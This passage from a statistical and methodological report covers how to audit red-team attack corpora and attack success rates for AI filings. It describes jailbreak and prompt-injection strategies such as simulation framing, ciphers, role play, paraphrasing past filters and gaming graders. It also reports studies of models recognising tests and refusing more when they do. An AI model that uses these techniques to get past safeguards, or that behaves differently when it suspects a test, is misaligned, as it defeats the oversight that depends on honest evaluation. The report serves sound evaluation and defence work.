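In most scenarios of the injection contest, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's visible answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. The first check is fairly dependable because it tests for a concrete event, such as whether the agent sent the money. The second is more subjective, and Dziemian and colleagues set its pass mark at 7 based on experience from earlier contests, without tuning it on the new data.

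AI judges also made the first decisions in the agent contest, and contestants could appeal to human experts. Appeals mostly correct attacks wrongly judged as failures, because contestants have no reason to dispute an undeserved success. The organizers later ran a stricter AI judge over the attacks before selecting some for a benchmark. An auditor should ask whether the corpus records the contest verdict or the stricter judge's.

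Contestants may attack the grader instead of the model. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports in the first bounty relied largely on weaknesses in the grading. Some participants elicited very long answers that scored points because of their length. Others reworded the question so innocently that the answer was of little use to a criminal. A provider that replays such prompts with a similar grader will record successes that pose little danger.

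Graders also fail on some submissions. In the public demo, Anthropic's automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% for one of the questions. The company found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run. The same error rate in the hypothetical case would affect 52 of the 20,000 prompts, more than four times the number of successes the provider reported.

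### Copies and near-copies

The injection contest's organizers removed duplicates by computing a fingerprint of each text and deleting repeats for the same model and scenario. Changing a single comma produces a different fingerprint, so this method removes exact copies but leaves near-copies. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all of which presented the situation as a simulation with a control panel. The template worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Together, the 63 attacks amount to one important discovery.

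There is no agreed way to deal with this. Dziemian and colleagues left repeated strategies in their data because they could not settle on a correct way to remove them. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger set of red-team findings may include many repeats of the same attack. An organizer can at least group similar prompts and report the number of groups and the size of the largest. If 8,000 of the 20,000 contest prompts were versions of a trick that the provider had already blocked, a single fix would account for 8,000 of the contest's 19,988 failed attacks.

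The exact repeats are still worth keeping in the raw log because they show how often the same attack works on a second or third try. A cleaned file no longer contains that information.

### Selection, release and transfer between models

Organizers rarely share everything they collect. For a reusable benchmark, the injection contest's organizers selected at most nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. Far more of these were against models that broke easily, with 344 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 against Claude Opus 4.5.

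This imbalance matters because attacks that work on strong models transfer much better than attacks that work on weak ones. When the organizers ran the whole set against every model, the 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5.

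The agent contest showed the same pattern. Attacks that had beaten robust models tended to work on less robust ones, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. One attack template, with only the harmful request changed, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and a third on Llama 3.3 70B. The organizers ran a selection of 4,700 successful attacks against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. Most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attacks.

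A corpus can therefore be a severe test of a model its contributors never saw, or almost no test at all, depending on how its prompts were chosen. The provider's 0.06% might mean that its model is robust, that most of the prompts had only ever worked on weak models, or that most had never worked on any model. To tell these apart, an auditor needs to know which model each prompt was written for and whether it worked on that model.

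For safety reasons, the organizers of the injection contest published only 95 attacks, all of which had succeeded against Qwen and failed against every closed model in the contest. A company with one of those closed models could replay all 95 and report that it had resisted almost every attack from a major international contest. The statement would be true but misleading, because the organizers had picked these attacks for their failure against such models.

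The companies involved have much better material. Each participating lab received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, and the British and American government institutes received the full set. NIST, whose centre for AI standards helped analyse the data, values such contests partly because the data can improve future evaluations. A lab can also train on the attacks it receives, and anyone can train on *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which Microsoft and its partners released publicly. The provider should state when it obtained the corpus and whether any of it was in the model's training data.

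### What a crowd finds and what it misses

Crowds produce varied attacks. In the injection contest, the organizers identified 27 strategies, including fake error messages, invented endorsements from colleagues and passages that imitate the model's reasoning. Participants in Anthropic's demo used ciphers and role play, and replaced the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

Participants also find problems that nobody asked them to look for. One report in the first bounty seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the participant had benefited from a software error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the filter had flagged an answer. A provider that replayed stored prompts against the filter alone would not have found this error.

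An attack corpus that a press release calls "global" may not cover many languages. In the injection contest, only 1,550 attempts (about 0.6%) switched languages or used a language other than English as a strategy, and these succeeded less than half as often as attempts using the most effective strategy. A provider that needs evidence about Swahili or local politics probably has to recruit people with that knowledge. Microsoft does this through an alliance with universities and regional experts (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*).

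The shortage of experts is a bigger problem, because few people can both get past a filter and tell whether the chemistry in the answer is right. The prize money in the agent contest came to about ten cents per attempt, which is enough to attract a wide variety of attacks but not much of a specialist's time. In one of Anthropic's later bounties, the only attack that got answers to all the questions took 100 hours to find.

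A crowd's failure to break a system is weak reassurance. In another of those bounties, participants sent 569,000 queries to a two-stage version of the filters, and none found a single method that got detailed answers to every question. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. A regulator who had seen only the bounty results would have overestimated the filters. For weapons and similar risks, a provider therefore needs specialists as well as a crowd.

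### A one-page provenance record

The organizer should fill in the record below when the contest closes, and every company that uses the corpus should attach it to its filing. "Unknown" is an acceptable entry and will be common for older corpora, but the provider must then claim less. In the hypothetical case, the provider could not explain why 19,988 prompts failed if the entry under "Source models" were "unknown".

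| Entry | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Origin | Organizer, sponsors, contest dates, corpus version and a fingerprint of the file |
| Contributors | How the organizer recruited them; numbers registered and active, with the definition of "active"; share of prompts from the busiest 10 and 50; languages and relevant expertise |
| Consent | Terms that contributors accepted, including later use of their prompts |
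| Targets | Every scenario or question, with attempts and successes for each, and the risk it represents |
| Access | What contributors could see, how many turns they had, and which filters were on |
| Source models | Model and version behind each prompt, and whether contributors knew which model they were attacking |
| Rewards | Prize rules, amounts paid and dates of any changes |
| Attempts | What counts as one attempt; numbers judged and not judged; whether full conversations survive |
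| Judging | Success criteria, type of judge, pass mark, appeals, and error rates from a hand-checked sample of both successes and failures |
| Duplicates | Method of removal, number removed, number of groups of similar prompts and size of the largest |
| Selection | How the organizer got from the full log to this file, and what it left out |
| Release | Who received which parts and when, and whether the provider trained on any of them |
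| Known gaps | Risks, languages, types of attack and kinds of expertise that the contest did not cover |

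## Calculating what an attack success rate shows

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so 12 successes in 20,000 attempts give a rate of 0.06%. The rate depends on what the provider counted as an attempt, what it counted as a success and which targets it included, and these choices are harder to find out than the arithmetic is to check. Any of them can change the rate more than a real improvement in the model would.

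### What goes into the fraction

Suppose the 20,000 prompts are 400 strategies, each in 50 slightly reworded variants, and only 60 of them concern biological or chemical harm. The provider could then report several rates from the same log.

| Unit | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 12 of 20,000 | 0.06% |
| Strategies, if all 12 successes used the same one | 1 of 400 | 0.25% |
| Strategies, if the 12 successes used different ones | 12 of 400 | 3% |
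| Prompts about biological or chemical harm | 0 of 60 | 0% |

All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. The rate for prompts is the share of prompts in this file that work, and the rate for strategies is the share of strategies that work in at least one wording. The zero covers the harms that regulators worry about most, but it is based on only 60 prompts.

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, published jailbreak studies usually report the share of attack goals that testers achieved, such as getting help with a phishing website, even though the term "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks. A goal may count as achieved if any one of several hundred attempts works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as a success only if every attempt works, in order to identify reliable attacks. If an attack works half the time and the tester tries it ten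 times, it has a 99.9% chance of counting as a success under the first rule and a 0.1% chance under the second.

Some reports give too little information to distinguish the success rate per prompt from the rate per response. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses a disclosure about Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which had four harmful outcomes among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience.

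The definition of success matters just as much. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had automatic graders sort a model's 900 responses to disguised harmful requests into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 16.9% of the responses as compliance but 52.0% as something other than a refusal. A company could honestly report either figure as its attack success rate, provided it stated how it defined success.

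### Why many published comparisons are not valid

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two attack success rates means comparing the probabilities they estimate. Each probability depends on a threat model, which specifies what counts as an undesirable response, which harmful requests attackers are likely to make, and what access, resources and number of tries they have. A comparison is sound if the two probabilities are comparable and each rate estimates its own probability accurately.

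One of their examples fails the first condition. A well-known study reported that its new attack, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests against Llama 2 13B Chat, while an established method called GCG succeeded on 31%. For each request, the new attack collected eight responses at each of 49 model settings and submitted the most promising of the 392 for grading. GCG got one response per request. If a request has a 1% chance of working on each try, it has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the extra tries alone could explain much of the gap.

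Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by sampling 49 responses to each request at each setting. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at almost all settings, but the rate for the best of 49 rose as the settings made the output more random. More randomness made many requests less likely to work, but it raised others from practically no chance to a small one, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

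Comparisons can also fail because of the grader. On average, the measured rate is:

measured rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true attack success rate, 50%. The grader is 80% accurate on both but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Changing the grader can even reverse a ranking. In one set of published results, the success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based grader, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT grader.

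The paper examines a handful of well-cited studies, so it does not establish what share of published comparisons is invalid. But its central point follows from ordinary probability, though it does not apply to red teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour. A provider that claims its 0.06% attack success rate is better than a competitor's 0.5% should therefore show that both models were tested on the same requests with the same number of tries, and report the grader's errors separately for each model. If the logs lack this detail, it may be impossible to correct the comparison later.

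Even a fair comparison needs a large sample. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited sets of harmful requests, contains 520 requests.

### How precise the 0.06% is

The contest replay had 12 successes in 20,000 attempts. Assuming for now that the grader makes no mistakes, the exact 95% interval (Clopper-Pearson) for the true success rate is about 0.03% to 0.10%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, 12 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, 12 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

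The calculation assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Its result applies only to attacks like those in the file, even if the interval is narrow.

Independence is doubtful when 50 prompts are variants of one strategy, because a model that resists one variant will probably resist most of the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

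design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of variants per strategy, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a strategy. With 50 variants and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. Dividing 20,000 by 15.7 gives an effective sample of about 1,270 prompts. The formula assumes that all strategies have the same number of variants and a similar correlation. An interval widens by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026), which is roughly four here.

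A correlation of 0.3 is a strong assumption for such rare successes, because it means that once one variant of a strategy has worked, any other variant has about a 30% chance of working, compared with 0.06% for prompts in general. The 12 successes would then probably come from very few strategies, perhaps only one. An auditor can check this in a few minutes by asking which strategy produced each success. If 12 different strategies produced them, the correlation is probably close to zero and the simple interval is about right.

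The usual shortcut of adding and subtracting about two standard errors does not work here. After the correction for clustering, it gives an interval from −0.07% to 0.19%, and a success rate cannot be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this kind of approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. The contest replay has far more prompts, but the approximation still fails because there were only 12 successes.

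Kaur also advises against putting the effective sample into the exact formula, because that formula needs a count of real trials. She recommends a model that represents the groups directly, such as a beta-binomial model, which lets the chance of success differ between strategies. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) offers another method, clustered standard errors, which estimates the dependence from the scores instead of assuming a correlation. If all variants of a strategy succeed or fail together, the method treats each strategy as a single observation.

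For a rough check, the auditor can count strategies. If one of the 400 worked, the exact interval for the share of strategies that work runs from less than 0.01% to about 1.4%. This result is much less impressive than 0.06% of 20,000, though both come from the same log.

### Sixty prompts and no successes

The provider might report that none of the prompts about biological or chemical harm succeeded. If each of the 60 had the same independent chance p of success, all of them would fail with probability (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

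upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 prompts the bound is 4.9%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of attempts and gives 5%. The provider therefore cannot rule out that the model fails on almost one in twenty such prompts. The other 19,940 prompts don't lower the bound unless the provider can show that resistance to them predicts resistance to the 60.

By Kaur's calculation, a model that gives in to 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 independent prompts without a failure. To keep that chance below 5%, the test needs 2,995 prompts for a rate of 0.1% and 29,956 for a rate of 0.01%. If a model passes 60 independent prompts without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its attack success rate is 4.9%. If many of those prompts are variants of the same few ideas, the true bound is higher.

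Kaur does not conclude that clean results are worthless. When failures would be common in an unsafe model, their absence is strong evidence. What matters is how much more often the test breaks an unsafe model than an acceptable one. If these chances are q1 and q0 per attempt, n independent failures multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by:

((1 − q1) / (1 − q0))^n

Suppose each of the 60 prompts has a 1% chance of breaking an unsafe model and a 0.5% chance of breaking an acceptable one. If all 60 fail, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by only about a quarter. If each prompt instead had a 30% chance of breaking an unsafe model, 60 failures would practically rule out that the model is unsafe.

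The provider can estimate q1 with what Kaur calls a positive control. It could send the 60 prompts to a version of the model that has the dangerous knowledge but few safeguards. If hardly any prompts succeed there either, their failure against the finished model means very little. Estimating q0 is harder, because the provider needs a model it already knows is acceptable.

### Successes that the grader missed

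In the contest case, people confirmed all 12 flagged responses. This rules out false alarms but not missed successes. Suppose an auditor draws 500 of the 19,988 unflagged responses at random, and people find two successes among them. The estimated number of missed successes is:

(2 / 500) × 19,988 ≈ 80

Adding the 12 that the grader found gives about 92 successes, or 0.46%, nearly eight times the reported rate. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on two cases. The exact 95% interval runs from about 10 to 290 missed successes, assuming that the 500 responses are a random, independent sample and that the people judged them correctly. Even if they had found none, up to about 120 missed successes would be plausible.

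In this sample, the grader caught only 12 of an estimated 92 successes, or about one in eight, even though it was right about 99.6% of the unflagged responses. High accuracy is easy to achieve when almost every response is a refusal, so an auditor should ask what share of the real successes the grader caught.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI and compared its automatic grader with human labels on 600 responses. The grader missed 23.6% of the successful attacks, including about a third of those in biology, and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes. The labellers were experienced red teamers but not biologists or chemists, so they judged whether an answer was specific and relevant, not whether it would work.

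In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a grader caught 69% of the successful attacks that a human annotator found in 618 responses. Many of those responses were chosen because they were difficult for the grader, so it probably misses a smaller share of successful attacks in normal use.

Bin Safi found much larger differences between graders. Eight graders labelled the same 900 responses under the same instructions, and the share they called compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. One small grader found no compliance in another model's 900 responses, yet agreed with the reference grader on 78.0% of them, mainly because most were clear refusals. The three smallest graders tended to label harmful answers as "evasive", often when the attack had framed the answer as a story or a historical account. Without those three, the highest rate on the first 900 responses was still twice the lowest.

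As a free check, Bin Safi suggests printing how many responses a grader put in each category. If the grader counted hundreds of evasions and zero or nine cases of compliance, people have good reason to read the evasions.

Graders can also flag harmless responses as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed 6,642 responses that an automatic grader had flagged as harmful and judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. Attacks that sample thousands of responses are especially prone to this error, because each response is another chance for a false alarm. People read only the flagged responses, so the study does not measure how many successes the grader missed. False alarms like these would not affect the contest replay, where people checked every flagged response.

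If a provider knows its grader's error rates, it can correct the measured rate with a formula that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts from earlier statistical work:

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it leaves unflagged. The provider must measure both on responses like its own. If it used FAR.AI's figures, a sensitivity of 76.4% and a specificity of 97.7%, its corrected success rate would be about −3%, which is impossible. A grader with that specificity would have raised about 460 false alarms in 20,000 responses, but the provider's grader flagged only 12 responses in total.

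*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula magnifies such mismatches when the grader is weak, because its denominator approaches zero. For a provider with so few successes, having people read a random sample of unflagged responses is simpler and safer.

### Attackers who try again

The 0.06% describes a single attempt. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

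1 − (1 − p)^K

At a success rate of 0.06% per attempt, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. Across the interval from 0.03% to 0.10%, that chance ranges from roughly 27% to 65%. If the true rate is 0.46%, as the auditor's sample suggests, the chance rises to 99%.

These figures apply to an attacker who keeps drawing new prompts at random from a large supply like the contest's, but not to one who sends the same prompt 1,000 times, because some prompts almost never work and others work often. An attacker who already knows one of the 12 successful prompts may need only a few attempts. A provider can make 1,000 attempts harder by suspending accounts after repeated attacks, but it has to show that attackers cannot just open new ones.

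In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how repeated tries affect attack success. They ran three automated attacks with 159 harmful requests against GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Within 1,000 tries per request, the attacks succeeded on 72% to 100% of requests, depending on the attack, the model and the grader. Both models are small and older than today's frontier models, so these percentages don't predict how a current model would perform, but they show that a single try can badly understate the risk.

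Feng and colleagues also tried to predict the result of 1,000 tries from the result of 100. When they applied the simple formula to each request's observed rate, their predictions were off by an average of 12 percentage points. A request that failed all 100 times has an observed rate of zero, so under the formula its predicted chance of ever working is also zero. They reduced the error to under 2 points by assuming that the requests' true chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The method depends on that assumption and on new requests resembling those in the test.

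One attack had a lower success rate than another on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth. A provider that ranks attacks by their success rate on a single try may therefore fix the less dangerous one first.

Timm and colleagues measure in dollars how persistent an attacker must be. They estimate that an attacker with their tools would spend an average of about $58 to find a "universal" jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A universal jailbreak is one that works on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could only calculate a minimum cost for those models. The costs would be different for an attacker without their tools, but a regulator can compare a cost with a plausible attacker's means more easily than it can interpret a rate of 0.06%.

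### Severity and the missing pass mark

The expected harm from misuse depends on the success rate, the number of attempts, and how severe the harm from each success is. At a million attempts a month, a rate of 0.06% means 600 successes, and even one would be too many if it gave a workable route to a nerve agent. The provider should therefore report a rate for each type of harm, since an average over all 20,000 prompts could hide a high rate in the most severe category.

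Severity also determines how much evidence a regulator should demand. Kaur sets the amount by comparing the harm of releasing an unsafe model with the harm of delaying a safe one. If the first is 100 times greater and the regulator starts out undecided, the test results should make the odds that the model is unsafe at least 100 times smaller. If the unsafe attack success rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, this requires 915 independent prompts without a successful attack. With the acceptable rate still half the unsafe rate, it requires 9,204 prompts for an unsafe rate of 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. For very rare but catastrophic failures, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger sets of prompts.

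None of the AI Act, the Code and the NIST framework sets a passing rate, and where they call for a limit, they let the company set it. This is inconvenient for auditors, but a universal figure would be easy to manipulate. The provider could halve its rate to 0.03% without improving anything by adding 20,000 prompts that no longer work on any model.

The choice of attacks can change the result even more. When Timm and colleagues combined known techniques at random, 63 of 1,000 combinations (6.3%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. When an experienced red teamer chose the combinations, 385 of 500 (77%) were. A regulator who required a rate below 10% would have approved the model after the random test and rejected it after the red teamer's.

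A regulator could instead specify the prompts, the number of tries and the grader as well as the rate, but developers would then have an incentive to train their models on that test. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard comes close to a pass mark, because it requires that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds it covers works reliably for weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say that failing it proves a model lacks state-of-the-art security, but passing does not guarantee that the model is secure.

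Without an official figure, the auditor can ask what limit the provider set before testing, for which harm and over how many attempts. Suppose the provider decided that at most 1% of single attempts to get help with biological or chemical weapons may succeed. Its 60 failed prompts could not show that the model met this limit. The provider would need about 300 independent prompts, all unsuccessful, and a grader that recognises a dangerous answer.

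## Checking whether old attacks are still a fair test

An accurate attack success rate can be misleading six months later, because the model, its safeguards and its attackers change while the prompts stay the same. Suppose the contest behind the 20,000 prompts ended in spring 2026, the organizer released the prompts that summer, and the provider replayed them in autumn against a model it had trained in between. The 0.06% might then mean that the model resists attacks in general, or only that it resists these prompts.

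### When the developer has trained on the corpus

Developers can contaminate a test without meaning to. Contestants post their best prompts on forums, where web crawlers collect them for training data, and a conscientious safety team will train its model on every attack it can find. This training makes the model safer, but it also makes those attacks a poor guide to how the model handles others.

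The easiest check is to look for a canary string, if the organizer put one in the file. An auditor can ask the provider to search its training data for the string, or test whether the model can complete it. If the model can, the file was almost certainly in the training data, but the auditor learns little if it can't, because people usually copy prompts without the string.

The provider can also search its training data for the attack prompts. *HARC* (2026), a paper on a safety training method, reports a search of this kind, which found that one training dataset shared topics with the paper's attack tests but contained none of the exact prompts. Shared topics are harmless and hard to avoid. Near-copies are a problem, and a search for exact matches misses them.

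Held-back attacks are a stronger check because they don't depend on the provider's records. The organizer keeps part of the corpus secret, and an outsider later runs both parts against the model. The organizer should hold back whole strategies, chosen at random, because a model trained on 49 variants of a trick has effectively seen the fiftieth. Near-copies are common even in well-known test sets. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that more than 45% of the prompts in AdvBench were nearly identical to another prompt in the set.

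If the contest organizer had held back 40 of 400 strategies, with 50 variants each, about one of those 2,000 prompts would be expected to succeed at the provider's 0.06% success rate. Twenty successes spread over many strategies would strongly suggest that the model had learned the released part, but two or three could be chance.

### When the defences fit the corpus too closely

A filter can also become too specialised even if it was never trained on the corpus. If its developers adjust it until it blocks a familiar set of attacks, it may recognise little beyond the wording of those attacks.

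*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available filters on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 new ones. The most accurate filter overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. For Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects contamination, but the new prompts may simply have been harder, and 145 is a small sample.

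*GuardNet* (2026) found an even larger drop. It reports that a widely used detector got a perfect F1 score (which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms) on a test set that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on 200 prompts published after the detector's release. The later prompts may also have been of a kind the detector wasn't built to catch. They came from JailbreakBench, which Young had counted among the public sources. Whether a prompt is "new" therefore depends on when the defence was released, so an auditor needs to know the dates of both the prompt and the defence.

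Paraphrasing is the most direct way to detect this problem. Golchin and Wetter argue that published prompts are full of alarming phrases, such as "without getting caught", that real attackers rarely use. They reworded three sets of prompts without changing the harmful request and tested the first two sets on ten models.

| Prompt set | Average success rate, original wording | Average success rate, reworded |
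|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

Golchin and Wetter work for the data company Labelbox, and an automatic grader judged the answers, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. The rewording may also have made some requests milder. But the differences are so large that a low attack success rate on the original prompts isn't evidence that a model would refuse the same requests worded differently.

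In the contest case, an auditor could pick 200 failed prompts from different strategies and have someone outside the provider's safety team write five paraphrases of each. The auditor should also send each original five times, so that both versions get the same number of tries. Someone must check that each paraphrase still asks for the same thing. Sending harmless requests that share the attacks' vocabulary also helps, because if the filter blocks those too, it is probably reacting to the words.

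Some stored prompts never worked, even on undefended models. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) found a fraction of such prompts while preparing a fixed set of attacks, and generated new ones until more than 90% of the target behaviours had an attack that worked. Kaur's positive control would expose such prompts in the contest file.

### When attackers have moved on

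Even a secret corpus goes out of date, because it can't include methods invented after the contest closed. An auditor can detect this by comparing the success rates of attacks from before and after the model's training ended or its safeguards last changed, whichever came later. If the earlier attacks succeed 0.06% of the time and the later ones succeed 3% of the time, the earlier figure no longer describes the threat.

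The date given for an attack should be when someone first used the method, because a prompt written in November 2026 may repeat a method from 2023. A model that withstood a file full of such prompts would look resistant to new attacks when it had faced none.

### What changes when the attacker can respond

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by researchers including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, provides the best-known evidence against relying on fixed attacks. It tested 12 published defences, including special instructions, extra training and separate filters, using adaptive attacks, which are revised in response to results. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

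For the defences of AI agents, the researchers ran a fixed attack template and an automated adaptive attack on the same benchmark:

| Target | Fixed template | Adaptive attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, a prompt-based defence | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard, a filter | 0% | 71% | 46 |
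| MetaSecAlign 70B, trained to resist injections | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The medians are small, though they exclude scenarios in which the attack never succeeded. A provider that tested only the fixed template on GPT-5 Mini would have reported a perfect result, even though attacks on the model usually succeeded after a few dozen revised attempts.

The study also included a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and the contestants beat every challenge. In one challenge, against GPT-5 Mini with an added defence, only 0.2% of submissions succeeded. That is the same order of magnitude as the contest provider's 0.06%, yet the defence had failed. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attack tried, at least one person succeeded every time, while the automated attack succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries each. But the people had an advantage in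 numbers, and of the three contestants who attempted all 29, only one did better than the automated attack.

The fixed test used a single template while the adaptive attack had hundreds of tries, so part of the gap comes from the number of tries rather than from adaptation. In some tests the attacker could also see a filter's confidence score, which an ordinary customer couldn't. The researchers left out designs in which an agent plans its actions before it reads untrusted material, because most of the attacks in their scenarios would have failed automatically. The study therefore doesn't show that every defence can be broken, but it does show that a defence can have a near-zero rate on fixed attacks and still offer almost no protection, which is enough to undermine the provider's filing.

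### Automated attackers in 2026

*Red-TTT* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of adaptation from that of persistence. It compared an automated attacker that learns during the attack with one that keeps drawing new attempts without learning. With 120 attempts each, the learning attacker succeeded 72.4% of the time on average and the other 55.9%, so adaptation added about 16.5 percentage points. A static replay does worse than either because it doesn't draw new attempts.

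*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) describes an automated researcher that forms a hypothesis about a weakness in a commercial AI agent, tests it and revises it. The researcher succeeded in 74% of cases during this search. When the developers removed the component that criticised its findings, that rate hardly changed, but success on cases held back from the search fell by almost 18 percentage points. An auditor reading a list of discovered attacks should therefore ask whether anyone tried them on fresh cases, because otherwise the list may include attacks that worked only by chance and are useless for later tests.

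The strongest commercial systems can also be jailbroken. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team had taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

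Attackers don't always win within their budget, as Timm and colleagues found with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The effort they need can also rise steeply. The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but jailbreaking one model for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert time as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. Replaying stored prompts might have missed this improvement if both models refused nearly all of them.

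### Models that recognise a test

Models' ability to tell a test from ordinary use, which researchers call "evaluation awareness", is well documented. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied open models that write out their reasoning. On published safety benchmarks, the models wrote that they were probably being tested in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. The trade news site Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

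Models can also distinguish a test from real use without saying so. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* looked for this in Llama 3.3 70B using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes could separate test prompts from real-world prompts and correctly classified current safety evaluations as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar internal distinction in all six models it examined.

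It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Studies have linked remarks about being tested to more refusals, which would make a model look safer in the test than in use. To find out why, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues suppressed 5,000 internal units associated with such remarks. The remarks almost disappeared, and one model, QwQ-32B, also refused less often. But the missing remarks explained only 4–10% of the drop in refusals. The units also carried signals for refusal, and preserving those signals reversed about half the drop.

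If a model refuses less after its developer suppresses test recognition, the developer may have damaged the refusal mechanism directly. An auditor therefore can't assume that the model had been refusing because it recognized the test.

The headline percentages also combine different reactions. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes a model's suspicion of a safety test from its suspicion of a formatting test, and warns that the overall percentage can change while the part relevant to safety doesn't. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, examines whether some apparent awareness is only a reaction to the format of benchmark questions.

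Models are most likely to recognize familiar published tests. Anthropic withheld the full results of one of its own test suites for Claude Haiku 4.5, according to the company's report on the model (quoted in Willison, 2025). The suite consisted of many similar variants of three extreme scenarios, including one designed to elicit blackmail. The model's outputs often mentioned that it was in a test, so Anthropic no longer trusted the results to represent the model's behavior in real situations. Auditors should give a provider credit for disclosing that a good score is unreliable, because few would volunteer it.

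Test recognition is probably a smaller problem for stored jailbreaks than for tests of a model's own conduct. If a criminal sends exactly the same text to the same configuration, nothing in the input distinguishes it from the test, so the model should refuse about as often. But the result may not hold for attacks that look more natural. A model might refuse a contest prompt because it looks like one, but help with the same request in the middle of an ordinary conversation about laboratory supplies.

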